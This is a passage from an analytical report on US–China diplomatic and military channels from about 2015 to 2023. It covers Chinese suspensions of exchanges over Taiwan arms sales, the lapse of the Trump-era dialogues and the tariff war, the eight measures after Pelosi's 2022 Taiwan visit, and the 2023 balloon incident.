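The next package came more than four years later. Its most prominent items were two surplus US Navy frigates, whose transfer Congress had authorised a year earlier. China summoned the senior American diplomat in Beijing and again threatened sanctions on the companies involved, but did not announce a general halt to military exchanges. In summer 2016 Chinese warships joined RIMPAC, the large American-led naval exercise off Hawaii, as they had in 2014.

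The arms sale's smaller price probably explains some of China's restraint. The two militaries had also expanded their exchanges since 2011. In November 2014, for example, they agreed on rules for encounters at sea and on notifying each other of major military activities. Cancelling all exchanges would have deprived China of access and status that its navy had asked for. In 2012, Chinese officers had asked Willard's successor why they had not been invited to RIMPAC.

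### The argument over who paid

American officials argued that China had no good reason to treat military contact differently from the rest of the relationship. In Singapore in June 2010, Gates said that economic and political cooperation had flourished despite decades of arms sales, and that military cooperation should do the same (Banusiewicz, 2010, *Gates Urges Positive U.S.-China Military Relations*). He warned that "there is a real cost to any absence of military-to-military relations" (Minnick, 2010, *At Shangri-La Dialogue, Gates Challenges China To Improve Military Relations*). Michael Schiffer, another Pentagon official, said in January 2011 that Beijing should not treat talks as a reward or a punishment.

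Gates's argument revealed to Beijing how much Washington wanted the talks, and critics in Washington thought this eagerness was the source of China's leverage. China could suspend exchanges, wait for American officials to ask for them back, and then choose when to agree. Randy Schriver, a former Pentagon and State Department official, called in 2011 for fewer contacts. Kan gave Congress several options, including making fewer "eager requests" and concentrating on the safety of American crews.

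Kurt Campbell, a former senior State Department official for Asia, wrote in 2014 that the United States tries to deter opponents by showing them its strength, while China does so by keeping them uncertain. By this reasoning, China might hardly miss the talks, since less contact could mean more deterrence. This fits the Chinese army's repeated refusal to discuss nuclear strategy, but not its requests to join exercises and tour bases. The army seems to have wanted American training and recognition but seen less value in talks about avoiding accidents, so China lost less when a suspension cancelled those talks than when it cancelled exercises.

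Beijing saw three arms packages in three years, each worth around $6 billion, as an open breach of the 1982 communiqué, and continuing friendly visits would have suggested that China accepted it. Chinese officers also rejected the American idea that contact produces trust. Chen Zhou, a researcher at China's Academy of Military Science, said in 2011 that Western armed forces treat openness as the starting point for trust, while China's army needs trust before it can be open. By that reasoning, an arms sale removes the trust that exchanges depend on, so suspending them is the least China can do. Some officers wanted to go much further, and in February 2010 Major General Luo Yuan suggested that China could sell some of its US government bonds in retaliation.

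Kan found no sign that Beijing punished Taiwan for buying the weapons, though it had reason to if they were an intolerable threat. Taiwan's president since May 2008, Ma Ying-jeou, had resumed talks with the mainland, and in June 2010, five months after Obama's notification, the two sides signed a major trade agreement. Beijing put its relations with Ma first and directed its protests at Washington. It also postponed a meeting of the Sanya Initiative, unofficial talks between retired American and Chinese officers, even though the group's American leader was one of its more sympathetic American contacts. That leader, the retired admiral Bill Owens, had publicly argued that the Taiwan Relations Act was harming relations with China.

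### Did the cuts deter sales?

China's suspensions of military exchanges did not stop US arms sales to Taiwan. Sixteen months after Bush's package led to the first suspension, Obama notified Congress of a package worth almost as much. Twenty months later, he notified Congress of another that was only slightly smaller.

China's pressure may have had more effect on what Washington sold and when. Neither Bush nor Obama notified Congress of the submarine design programme or agreed to sell Taiwan new F-16s. Both held back notifications for long periods, and Obama sent none in 2009, the year of his first visit to China. The gap of more than four years without a notification before December 2015 is the best evidence that Beijing gained something from its pressure.

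But there are other explanations for each of these refusals. Taiwan had spent years arguing over whether it could afford submarines, and Ma's government missed its goal of spending 3 percent of national income on defence. Presidents also had reasons to protect summits and economic talks, whether or not military exchanges were at risk. The refusals also did not last, and in 2019 the Trump administration approved the sale of 66 new F-16s for about $8 billion.

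Delaying the notifications may have made the disputes worse. Kan warned that when presidents held sales back and then announced them together, Beijing could interpret the delay as a change of policy and raise its demands. The Taiwan Relations Act requires the president and Congress to decide on arms "based solely" on their judgement of Taiwan's needs, so presidents cannot explicitly trade arms sales for talks. But the Act sets no deadline for sending a notification, so a president who wants to avoid a quarrel with Beijing can wait.

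## 2017–2020: what happened to the dialogues during the first trade war

By the end of Obama's presidency, the two governments had about 100 active channels, on subjects from disability rights to nuclear security. Hass (2020), who had worked on China in Obama's White House, found only three left by late 2020. One was for carrying out a trade deal, another was for avoiding military accidents, and the third was contact between the leaders, which had lapsed that year.

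Between 2017 and 2020, Trump fought a tariff war with China and sold Taiwan the new F-16 fighters that his two predecessors had withheld. The events of those years don't fit well with the pattern suggested by China's earlier suspensions, in which Beijing halts talks openly over Taiwan but lets them lapse over tariffs.

### The four Mar-a-Lago dialogues

Trump and Xi first met on April 6 and 7, 2017, at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's estate in Florida. They replaced the yearly Strategic and Economic Dialogue with four cabinet-level dialogues and promised "an ambitious agenda and meeting schedule", according to the White House's *Statement from the Press Secretary on the United States-China Visit*. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported that the leaders started the security and economic dialogues during the visit. All four dialogues met in 2017, but only one met again.

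| Dialogue | American chairs | Meetings | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic and security | Secretaries of state and defence | June 2017, November 2018 | China postponed the second meeting by a few weeks; Washington abandoned the dialogue in 2019 |
| Economic | Secretaries of the treasury and commerce | July 2017 | Lapsed by November 2017 |
| Social and cultural | Secretary of state | September 2017 | Lapsed |
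| Law enforcement and cybersecurity | Attorney general and secretary of homeland security | October 2017 | Lapsed |

The economic dialogue failed first. Mohsin and McKee report in *U.S. official* that Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross opened the July meeting by scolding China over its trade surplus. The two sides could not produce a joint statement, and both pulled out of the closing news conference. In November, David Malpass, a senior Treasury official, said the dialogue had "stalled" and there were no plans to revive it, according to Asia Times.

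Malpass went further in March 2018, telling a conference in Buenos Aires that the Treasury had "discontinued" the dialogue. Hours later he told reporters, "I misspoke". The Treasury's spokesman then denied that the dialogue had ended, but said the department was now focusing on private talks between Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin and senior Chinese officials. The two governments never held the dialogue again. The next administration had no plans to bring it back, according to the South China Morning Post's *How have US-China talks failed and succeeded in recent years?*.

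Trump's first tariffs aimed specifically at China took effect in July 2018, about eight months after Malpass called the dialogue stalled, so they cannot have caused the lapse. A better explanation is that the administration had lost faith in regular talks. According to Hass, officials believed that China was too different to be influenced by diplomacy, that meetings gave the Communist Party undeserved legitimacy, that earlier presidents had been "suckers" for dialogues without results, and that they already understood what China wanted. Hass disagreed with this policy, but Malpass's statements support his account.

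The end of the law enforcement and social dialogues is harder to explain, because neither government announced it. Digital Watch's *First US-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue takes place* records that officials at the October 2017 law enforcement meeting agreed to make full use of an existing hotline for serious cyber incidents. Neither dialogue met in 2018. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Relations* (2019) suggests two causes, vacant senior posts in Washington and rising tension between the countries. Tariffs were only one of many sources of that tension.

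The loss of the economic dialogue created a practical problem. In early 2018 Xi sent his chief economic adviser, Liu He, to see Mnuchin. Liu reportedly asked for a single contact who could give him a list of what the United States wanted.

### Tariffs and the trade negotiation

In March 2018 the US trade representative, Robert Lighthizer, published the findings of an investigation, accusing China of forcing foreign companies to hand over technology and of stealing trade secrets by hacking. Trump used the findings to impose tariffs under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows a president to act against unfair foreign practices.

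| Start date | Added US tariff | Chinese goods covered | China's retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 6, 2018 | 25% | $34 billion | 25% on $34 billion of US goods |
| August 23, 2018 | 25% | $16 billion | 25% on $16 billion |
| September 24, 2018 | 10%, raised to 25% in 2019 | $200 billion | 5–10% on $60 billion, later up to 25% on some goods |
| September 1, 2019 | 15% | About $120 billion | 5–10% on part of a $75 billion list |

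The tariffs produced more economic talks than the lapsed dialogue had. By the end of July 2019, negotiators had held 12 rounds. These talks followed no fixed schedule and had a much narrower purpose than the dialogue, but both governments needed them because only a deal would remove the tariffs.

Beijing did sometimes refuse to talk. It openly cancelled a round of trade talks planned for late September 2018 because of the US tariff on $200 billion of Chinese goods. The simple rule would predict this response for Taiwan. The refusal lasted only until the two leaders prepared to meet.

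Trump and Xi had dinner in Buenos Aires on December 1, 2018, during a G20 summit. Trump agreed to wait 90 days before raising the 10 percent tariff to 25 percent, an increase he had planned for January 1. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Relations* (2018), the White House said the negotiations would cover "structural changes" to China's economy, while China said only that its reforms would "gradually resolve" American concerns. Trump put Lighthizer in charge of the talks, with Mnuchin supporting him, according to the Pacific Forum's *A Deal Is Struck in Buenos Aires* (2019).

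On the day of the dinner, Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, a senior executive of the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei and the daughter of its founder. Washington wanted to try her over alleged violations of its sanctions on Iran. China retaliated mainly against Canada, detaining two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor, and later stopping purchases of Canadian canola seed and meat. The trade talks with Washington went ahead in January. Trump had told Reuters that he might intervene in Meng's case if it would help him get a trade deal.

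The talks broke down in May 2019 after American officials accused China of withdrawing concessions from the draft. Trump raised the tariff on the $200 billion of goods to 25 percent, and the Commerce Department put Huawei on a list that barred American companies from supplying it without a licence. Trump and Xi met again in Osaka on June 29 and agreed to restart negotiations. Trump held back a tariff on most of the remaining imports and promised to relax some of the restrictions on Huawei.

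The Osaka truce lasted barely a month. After another round of talks in Shanghai, Trump announced new tariffs on August 1. China let its currency weaken and its companies stopped buying American farm goods, and on August 5 the Treasury labelled China a currency manipulator. The negotiators still reached an outline agreement in October, and Trump and Liu signed the Phase One deal in Washington on January 15, 2020.

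China promised to buy $200 billion more American goods and services over two years than at 2017 levels, but fell far short. The United States halved the September 2019 tariff to 7.5 percent and dropped another round planned for December, but kept the 25 percent tariffs.

The deal also created a channel for the two governments. Lighthizer and a Chinese vice-premier were to review progress every six months, and each government would run an office for complaints. If the governments could not settle a complaint, the one that had made it could take proportionate measures, such as new tariffs. If the other thought those measures were in bad faith, it could leave the agreement. The Mar-a-Lago dialogues had no comparable procedure for a serious dispute.

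### The military cancellations of 2018

On May 23, 2018, the Pentagon made the year's first cut to military cooperation with China by withdrawing its invitation to that summer's RIMPAC naval exercise. The Pentagon called the withdrawal "an initial response" to China's deployment of missiles and radar-jamming equipment on disputed islands in the South China Sea (full statement in Erickson, 2018, *Official Pentagon Statement on China's Dis-invitation from Participating in 2018 RIMPAC Exercise*).

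According to the Asia Society's *Was China's RIMPAC Exclusion an Opening Salvo or a Wasted Shot?*, Chinese leaders complained but were unlikely to risk a broader dispute over the exercise. They received Defence Secretary Jim Mattis in Beijing the following month. Congress then made the exclusion hard to reverse by barring China from future exercises unless it met several conditions, including a four-year record of helping to stabilise the region.

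A more serious break came in September, when four disputes overlapped:

- **September 20:** Washington imposed sanctions on the Equipment Development Department, which buys weapons for China's armed forces, and on its director, Li Shangfu. The department had bought Russian fighters and air-defence missiles, and the sanctions came under a 2017 law aimed partly at Russia's arms trade.
- **September 22:** Beijing summoned the American ambassador and recalled its navy chief, Shen Jinlong, from a visit to the United States. It also postponed a three-day meeting between the two militaries' joint staffs, due to start on September 25.
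- **September 24:** The 10 percent tariff on $200 billion of goods took effect, and Washington announced a $330 million sale of aircraft parts to Taiwan. China then refused to let an American warship visit Hong Kong.
- **September 30:** A Chinese destroyer nearly hit the American destroyer *Decatur* in the South China Sea.

The joint staff talks had begun only in 2017, to work out how the two militaries should communicate in a crisis. The Congressional Research Service has linked their suspension to both the sanctions and the Taiwan sale. But Beijing postponed the talks two days before the sale, and Delaney reported in *Tension escalates as China summons US ambassador over military sanctions* that it was then demanding that Washington "revoke the sanctions". Taiwan is a more likely cause of the refused port call.

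It may also have helped delay the diplomatic and security dialogue, which Mattis had planned to attend in Beijing in mid-October. *U.S., China hold security talks amid trade tensions* (Pennington, 2018) says the two sides postponed it after the arms sale and the near-collision. *Another US-China Dialogue Bites the Dust* (The Diplomat, 2018) says China would not make a senior military official available, and concluded that the dialogue was finished.

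The meeting took place in Washington on November 9, less than a month late. Beijing wanted calm before the Buenos Aires dinner, and Yun Sun, a China specialist at the Stimson Center, told Pennington that China was "in damage control mode". Later in November, Beijing let an American aircraft carrier visit Hong Kong. As in 2010, an approaching leaders' meeting gave China a reason to restore contacts it had cut over an arms sale.

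*Why the U.S. and Chinese Militaries Aren't Talking Much Anymore* (Haenle, 2021) reports that the Trump administration abandoned the security dialogue in 2019. China's earlier suspension had been brief. The sanctions on Li were still in place when he became defence minister in 2023, and the Congressional Research Service (2023) reports that China insisted he could not meet his American counterpart until Washington lifted them.

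### China's controls on fentanyl

Fentanyl and other synthetic opioids accounted for more than 28,000 overdose deaths in the United States in 2017. Much of the illegal supply came from China. Beijing had banned 25 fentanyl variants one at a time, but chemists could slightly alter the molecule to make a new variant that was still legal. Washington wanted China to control the entire class.

Xi promised to control fentanyl-type drugs as a class at the Buenos Aires dinner, where Trump also agreed to delay the tariff increase. The timing suggests an exchange, although neither government formally made its promise conditional on the other's. China's controls took effect on May 1, 2019. Trump raised tariffs later that month, but Beijing kept the controls in force. Repealing them would have meant legalising dangerous drugs at home, which made them a poor tool for retaliation.

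The controls partly worked. China ceased to be the main source of finished fentanyl entering the United States, but traffickers began shipping the ingredients to Mexico and making the drug there. When Trump announced new tariffs in August, he complained that Xi had not kept his promise. But police cooperation continued, even though the cabinet-level law enforcement dialogue had lapsed. In November, two years after the dialogue last met, a court in Hebei province convicted nine people of trafficking fentanyl in a case that began with an American tip.

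### The 2019 F-16 sale

On August 20, 2019, the administration notified Congress that it planned to sell Taiwan 66 new F-16s for about $8 billion. The package was worth more than any that had led China to halt military exchanges between 2008 and 2011.

China's foreign ministry demanded that Washington cancel the sale and threatened sanctions on the companies involved, but China did not announce a halt to military talks. In November 2019, three months after the F-16 notification, Defence Secretary Mark Esper met his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, in Bangkok. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military-to-Military Relations* (2021) gives 2018 as the last time China limited military ties. It omits a cut in December 2019, when Beijing stopped American warships from visiting Hong Kong because Trump had signed a law supporting the city's protesters.

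This may be partly because China had fewer exchanges left to cancel. The two militaries reported 41 contacts in 2014, but never more than 20 a year under Trump. The Defence Consultative Talks, one of the most senior channels, had not taken place since 2014. The Pentagon had also narrowed its aims from building trust to avoiding accidents, which left fewer of the visits and exercises that the Chinese army valued.

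Beijing also had a trade deal to protect. In the weeks after the notification, its negotiators were trying to prevent further tariff rises, and a public break over Taiwan could have made that harder. The trade deal probably mattered more than the shortage of exchanges to cancel, since China could still have refused the Bangkok meeting, as it had refused to receive Gates in 2010.

### Washington's cuts in 2020

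In January 2020, the month of the Phase One deal, the US government announced that it would close the Peace Corps programme in China. Volunteers had taught English there since 1993, and the programme had recently cost about $4 million a year. Republican senators who wanted to end it argued that China had become too rich to need American aid. The coronavirus outbreak forced the volunteers to leave within weeks, before the planned closing date.

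The pandemic then damaged relations much more widely, as Trump blamed China for the spread of the virus. On July 14, after Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong, he signed an order ending the city's special treatment under American law. In the same order, he told officials to end the Fulbright programme, which pays for academic exchanges, for both Hong Kong and mainland China.

A week later Washington gave China 72 hours to close its consulate in Houston, which American officials accused of directing espionage and the theft of research. Beijing responded by closing the American consulate in Chengdu. Washington made all of these cuts except the one in Chengdu, and neither tariffs nor Taiwan had caused them. They were harder to reverse than a postponed meeting because they removed offices and staff.

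The trade channel lasted longer. On August 9 Health Secretary Alex Azar arrived in Taiwan, the most senior American official to visit since 1979, and Chinese fighters crossed the middle of the Taiwan Strait the next day. Trump then said he had called off the six-month review of the Phase One trade deal because he did not want to talk to China, but Lighthizer and Mnuchin still held it by telephone with Liu on August 24.

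Military talks became less reliable towards the end of the year. Officials from the two defence ministries met by video in late October to discuss crisis communication, but the military maritime talks planned for December did not take place, and each side blamed the other.

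## August 2022: China's eight measures after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan

By the summer of 2022 the Biden administration had restored some of the US–China contacts lost under Trump. John Kerry went to China twice in 2021 for climate talks. Military contact recovered more slowly. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin spent months trying to reach General Xu Qiliang, China's highest-ranking officer, before settling for a call with the defence minister, Wei Fenghe, in April 2022, according to Military Times' *Pentagon chief speaks for 1st time to Chinese counterpart* (2022). Austin and Wei met in Singapore in June, and in early July General Mark Milley, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke by video with his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng. China therefore had more to cut when it announced its eight measures in August than it would have had at the end of Trump's first term.

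### From a leaked plan to missile drills

On April 6, 2022, a Japanese broadcaster reported that Pelosi was about to visit Taiwan. She tested positive for Covid-19 the next day and postponed the trip. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had already called it a "malicious provocation" and promised a firm response. The delay gave Beijing nearly four months to prepare its response. *The 2022 Pelosi Visit to Taiwan* (Scobell, Shao and colleagues, 2025), a joint American and Chinese study, draws on interviews with more than a dozen officials and analysts in each country. The Americans interviewed generally thought Beijing had used the time to plan.

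The Financial Times reported on July 19 that Pelosi would visit Taiwan in August. President Biden told reporters the next day that the military thought the trip was "not a good idea right now", which suggested to some in Beijing that he might stop it. A week later China's defence ministry warned that its forces would "not stand idly by".

Biden and Xi spoke for two hours and 20 minutes on July 28. Xi reportedly asked Biden to find a way to prevent Pelosi's visit, and Biden replied that Congress was an independent branch of government (Glaser, *US-China Relations Sink Further Amid Another Taiwan Strait Crisis*, 2022). A senior official told reporters that the leaders had also discussed working together on climate change, health security and counternarcotics, and that their teams would follow up on all three (White House, *Background Press Call on President Biden’s Call with President Xi Jinping*,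 2022). Eight days after the call, China suspended talks with the US on climate change and counternarcotics.

The two sides disagreed afterwards about what the call had meant. Some of the Chinese interviewed by Scobell and colleagues believed Xi would not have taken part unless Biden had already agreed that Pelosi would stay away. Others thought both leaders knew she would go and wanted to limit the damage. Many of the Americans said Beijing did not understand that a president cannot forbid a Speaker to travel. Several Chinese interviewees answered that presidents do influence Congress, and their colleagues at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies cited Bill Clinton's personal lobbying for permanent normal trade relations with China. But persuading undecided members to vote for a bill is different from stopping a Speaker who has made up her mind, and Biden needed Pelosi's help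 to pass his own legislation.

Pelosi's office published an itinerary on July 31 that left out Taiwan. She landed in Taipei late on August 2, and that night a Chinese vice-foreign minister summoned the American ambassador, Nicholas Burns. She met Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, the next day and left that evening. The last Speaker to visit before her was Newt Gingrich in 1997, and his trip drew a much milder response.

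China began its main drills on August 4, after Pelosi had left. Its forces fired an estimated 11 ballistic missiles into the waters around Taiwan, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2022). Japan reported that five landed in its exclusive economic zone, where it controls fishing and other resources. Biden kept the aircraft carrier *Ronald Reagan* in the area and postponed a routine test of a Minuteman III nuclear missile.

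Beijing also punished Taiwan directly, which it had avoided doing during the arms-sale disputes of 2008–2011. It stopped importing more than 2,000 Taiwanese food products and exporting natural sand to the island. Its measures against the United States came on the afternoon of August 5.

### The eight measures

The foreign ministry's announcement consists of one sentence of complaint and a numbered list. *PRC actions in response to Speaker Pelosi's visit to Taiwan*, from the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, reproduces the Chinese text. The announcement uses *quxiao* ("cancel") for the three military items and *zanting* ("suspend for now") for the other five.

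| | Channel | Beijing's term | When it came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Talks between theatre commanders | Cancelled | September 2024, by video |
| 2 | Defence policy coordination talks | Cancelled | January 2024 |
| 3 | Military maritime talks | Cancelled | April 2024 |
| 4 | Repatriation of illegal immigrants | Suspended | By June 2024, when a charter flight took 116 people to China |
| 5 | Legal assistance in criminal matters | Suspended | No clear public date |
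| 6 | Work against transnational crime | Suspended | In stages from early 2024 |
| 7 | Counternarcotics | Suspended | Agreed in November 2023; working group met in January 2024 |
| 8 | Climate talks | Suspended | November 2022 |

On paper, China's cancellations were narrower than its suspensions. Glaser describes them as covering three meetings planned for the second half of 2022, whereas each suspension halted a whole area of work. The cancellations looked harsher because, as The Diplomat's *China Suspends Military Dialogues, Climate Change Talks With US* (2022) pointed out, a suspension could be temporary. But Beijing's choice of verb was a poor guide to how long each break would last. The three cancelled military channels stayed shut for at least 17 months, and the suspended climate talks resumed in a little over three.

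**Theatre commanders.** China divides its armed forces into regional theatre commands, and the Eastern and Southern commands often meet American ships and aircraft at close range. A call between commanders could keep such an encounter from escalating. The Chinese text refers to "arranging" a call, so Beijing seems to have cancelled one that had not yet taken place.

**Defence policy coordination talks.** Officials from the two defence ministries had held these talks roughly once a year since 2005, lately to discuss crisis management. Beijing had never cancelled them before, according to the South China Morning Post's *What defence dialogues did Beijing cancel after Pelosi’s Taiwan trip*.

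The yearly military maritime talks had resumed in 2021, after the failed session of December 2020. China took 20 months to resume them after the August 2022 suspension, though it had done so within nine months in the 2010 freeze.

**Repatriation.** American officials had long complained that China was slow to take back citizens the United States wanted to deport. In late 2021 a State Department official said China had become more willing to discuss this and its bans on certain Americans leaving the country. The suspension stopped that progress just before the number of Chinese migrants crossing from Mexico rose steeply. American border officers arrested Chinese citizens there more than 37,000 times in 2023.

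**Criminal legal assistance.** Under an agreement signed in 2000, each government can ask the other for evidence, documents and witness statements. Prosecutors use it case by case, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether cooperation has stopped or resumed.

**Transnational crime** is the vaguest item on the list. It covers police work on crimes such as smuggling and fraud, and overlaps with the items before and after it. The 2019 Hebei fentanyl case could have come under any of the three.

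**Counternarcotics.** China stopped working with American officials on the chemicals traffickers use to make fentanyl, many of which come from China. Washington had already been dissatisfied with that cooperation. China kept its 2019 controls on fentanyl-type drugs in force.

**Climate.** In April 2021, Kerry and his counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, had issued a joint statement in Shanghai on cutting emissions from industry and power. At the Glasgow climate summit that November, the two governments agreed to set up a working group on climate action during the 2020s. China suspended climate talks less than 100 days before the next summit, COP27 in Egypt.

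### What Beijing left alone

The list did not include economic and trade talks. Knickmeyer, Rising and Miller (2022) noted in *China cuts off vital U.S. contacts over Pelosi Taiwan visit* that China still hoped Biden would lift Trump's tariffs. On August 26, three weeks after the announcement, financial regulators from the two countries agreed to let American inspectors examine the audits of Chinese companies listed in New York. The two countries had argued about these inspections for 15 years, and without a deal more than 250 companies, worth $1.3 trillion, might have had to leave American exchanges. China was thus willing to settle a hard dispute that month when its own companies could have lost their American listings.

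Diplomats also kept talking, though at first mostly to complain. The White House summoned China's ambassador, Qin Gang, on August 4 over the drills. Wendy Sherman, the deputy secretary of state, met him on August 24 to discuss Taiwan, embassy operations and Covid-19 restrictions. Preparations also continued for a meeting between Biden and Xi, which the leaders had discussed in their July call. On August 12, Kurt Campbell, Biden's coordinator for Asia, confirmed that the two leaders had told their teams to work out the details, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Call by Kurt Campbell* (2022).

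Whether the military lines stayed open is harder to judge. John Kirby, the White House's national security spokesman, said on August 5 that the cuts did not "completely eliminate the opportunities" for senior officers to talk, and that some tactical contact remained possible (Defense One's *In ‘Irresponsible Act,’ China Trims Defense Communications with US* (2022)). A Pentagon spokesman, Todd Breasseale, accused China of "strictly limiting its defense engagements", and the Pentagon said it was still open to building ways to communicate in a crisis. In Xue (2022), *US, China Trade Accusations Over Beijing’s Military Action Around Taiwan*, Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security counted four senior lines that were "possibly still functioning": those between the two presidents, their chief foreign-policy advisers, the defence ministers and the top officers.

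But during the week of the visit, Chinese officers did not return calls from Austin and Milley, according to a Politico report cited in the South China Morning Post's *China ‘justified’ in cancelling defence talks with US*. An American official said Washington did not regard this as a formal severing of ties. China's defence ministry neither confirmed nor denied the report. Its spokesman, Wu Qian, said that "communication requires sincerity", according to Prothom Alo's *China defends ditching US talks, says Washington must bear 'serious consequences'*. Prueher's calls had also gone unanswered after the EP-3 collision in 2001. Both times the lines existed and the Chinese side chose not to use them, so Kirby's assurance was accurate but did not mean much during the drills.

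### Counting the cost

The missiles that landed off Japan show how the unanswered calls might have been useful. People whom Scobell and colleagues interviewed in both countries thought China had not meant to send a message by hitting Japan's exclusive economic zone. One American guessed that the officers who chose the targets had used an inaccurate map. China's foreign ministry, which does not recognise the zone, said only that it had issued alerts in advance. Japan protested, and the incident went no further. But if a missile had hit a ship, American commanders would have wanted to know within minutes whether it was an accident.

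Washington announced the delay of the Minuteman test to calm Beijing, but the Chinese interviewees did not recognise it as a signal until Americans explained it later at an unofficial meeting. The Americans mostly overlooked a Chinese policy paper of August 10, which some of the Chinese interviewees described as a message of reassurance about peaceful reunification. Working-level talks might have cleared up these misunderstandings, but Beijing had just cancelled them. The July call between the presidents had also gone wrong, however, so more talks would not necessarily have helped.

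Climate negotiators lost 101 days, from August 5 to November 14, including most of the preparation for COP27 and the summit's first week. John Podesta, who had advised Obama on climate, told E&E News that other countries would carry on but that the negotiation would be "all that much more difficult". The two governments did not start the Glasgow working group until November 2023, two years after agreeing to create it, and the suspension explains only part of that delay. No one has shown that the suspension raised either country's emissions, which depend far more on domestic policy than on meetings between envoys.

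The loss of cooperation on fentanyl was probably more serious, because the suspension lasted 15 months and the trade in ingredients continued throughout. In March 2022 the United Nations drug commission had voted to put three of the ingredients under international control, but China did not add them to its own controlled list until September 2024, after the counternarcotics talks had resumed. Synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl, killed about 74,000 people in the United States in 2022. That was only slightly more than in 2021, when the two governments were still cooperating, so it is not possible to tell from the total how many deaths the suspension caused. Beijing expected the suspension to hurt the United States because so many Americans were dying. China had few addicts of its own, so it gave up little by suspending cooperation.

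China did not suspend trade talks, but its military drills made it harder for Biden to grant the tariff relief it wanted from them. Before the visit, some of his senior officials, including Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen, wanted to remove some of the tariffs on Chinese goods to lower prices for American consumers. According to Glaser, the drills made the administration wary of looking weak, and by the end of August Biden had still not decided.

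The cuts also did not keep American politicians away. Senator Ed Markey led a delegation to Taipei on August 14, and the governor of Indiana, Senator Marsha Blackburn and the governor of Arizona followed before the end of the month. The Chinese interviewees credited the military drills with one success. The next Speaker, Kevin McCarthy, met Tsai in California in 2023 instead of going to Taiwan.

### Who had broken what

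US officials treated the suspension of climate talks as the least defensible of the eight measures. Kerry said that suspending cooperation "doesn't punish the United States" but "punishes the world, particularly the developing world". Campbell asked Beijing to reopen the channels "not for our sake, but because this is what the world demands". US officials also said that Pelosi's trip had a precedent and did not change US policy. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, called the crisis "manufactured" in the US Department of Defense's *USD (Policy) Dr. Kahl Press Conference*.

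A spokesperson for China's embassy in Washington replied that China had told the United States "well in advance" that a visit would disrupt cooperation, and that there was no reason for surprise. China Daily quoted the spokesperson as saying that "the US cannot represent the whole world" and that China would keep working with other countries on climate. Xie told the newspaper that the United States was fully responsible for the state of climate cooperation.

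The eight measures reflected the position Wang had given Kerry in 2021 with his image of the oasis. The Biden administration often spoke of "guardrails", meaning talks and rules to prevent accidents. A month before the visit, a Chinese spokesman, Zhao Lijian, said the three joint communiqués were already the guardrails. The Chinese interviewees in the joint study also saw the measures as rejecting Washington's habit of sorting China policy into competition, cooperation and confrontation.

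Kerry's claim is somewhat persuasive. The two countries produced nearly 40 percent of the world's fossil-fuel emissions, and their joint deals in 2014 and 2021 had helped bring other governments to agreement. Beijing's promise to keep working through multilateral meetings only partly addresses his claim. China had, however, warned Washington repeatedly and publicly since April.

China's choice of what to suspend weakens its case that the breach over Taiwan made cooperation impossible, since the audit deal survived. China mostly suspended things the Biden administration had asked for and kept things it wanted itself. This was tactical linkage, though that does not mean the anger over Taiwan was false. Kirby played down the military cancellations by saying that Beijing "regularly goes after these sorts of engagements", which gave China little reason to think that cancelling them again would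 change anyone's mind.

### A partial repair at Bali

By November both leaders faced less political pressure at home. Xi had to avoid looking soft on Taiwan before the October party congress, where he secured a third term as party leader. The American midterm elections were also over. Biden and Xi met for about three hours on November 14 on the Indonesian island of Bali, the day before a G20 summit. It was their first face-to-face meeting since Biden became president.

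Biden and Xi agreed to let senior officials resume work on climate change, along with economic stability, health and food security. Kerry and Xie restarted formal talks that week at COP27. On November 22, Austin met Wei in Cambodia.

The leaders did not restore the other seven items. Drug and police cooperation stayed suspended, and the three military meetings were not rescheduled. Beijing reversed the measure that had drawn the most criticism from other countries, at a summit many of them attended, and kept those that mainly hurt the United States. The defence ministers' meeting did not lead to regular contact either, and the two had not spoken again by the end of February 2023, according to Stars and Stripes (2023).

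Biden and Xi had also agreed in Bali that Secretary of State Antony Blinken would visit Beijing to continue repairing relations. He was about to leave in February 2023 when a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States.

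## 2023: the balloon, the cancelled Blinken trip and the recovery to Woodside

This time Washington pulled out, postponing Antony Blinken's trip to China on the day he was due to leave. He would have been the first American secretary of state to visit since 2018. Washington did not suspend any channel, but high-level contact largely stopped until May. The two governments then repaired relations step by step and published accounts of most of those steps, so the 2023 recovery is the best documented of the period.

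### From Alaska to South Carolina

The balloon was about 200 feet tall and flew at around 60,000 feet, well above airliners. It entered American airspace over Alaska's Aleutian Islands on January 28, 2023, according to Army Times (2023), then crossed western Canada and came back over Idaho on January 31. By February 1 it was above Montana, where Malmstrom Air Force Base has one of the country's three fields of nuclear missile silos. A former newspaper editor in Billings noticed it and photographed it with a friend. The Pentagon confirmed the next day that it was tracking a Chinese surveillance balloon.

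China's foreign ministry said the balloon was a civilian airship, used mainly for weather research, that westerly winds had blown far off course. The ministry said it regretted the "unintended entry". American officials later agreed that winds had carried the balloon towards North America, but they thought it was a spying device meant for Guam and Hawaii. They had tracked it since its launch from the island of Hainan.

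On February 1, Biden approved shooting the balloon down, but his commanders advised waiting because the debris could hurt people on the ground. An F-22 fighter destroyed it off the coast of South Carolina on the afternoon of February 4. China protested the next day against the use of force on a civilian aircraft.

### Why Blinken stayed at home

Blinken's meetings in Beijing were to start on Sunday, February 5. On Thursday he was still prepared to travel, Lee (2023) reported in *America's top diplomat is cancelling his high-stakes trip to China*, but on Friday he postponed the trip. Officials said the balloon had violated American sovereignty and would have dominated the visit. Going ahead that weekend would have "significantly narrowed the agenda", a State Department official told reporters, according to Semafor.

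Domestic politics also weighed on the decision. Trump and Nikki Haley, both running for president, demanded that Biden shoot the balloon down at once, and Republicans in Congress accused him of weakness towards China. The State Department said it had consulted Congress before postponing the trip. The House later condemned China by 419 votes to 0, so Democrats were also unlikely to defend a friendly visit.

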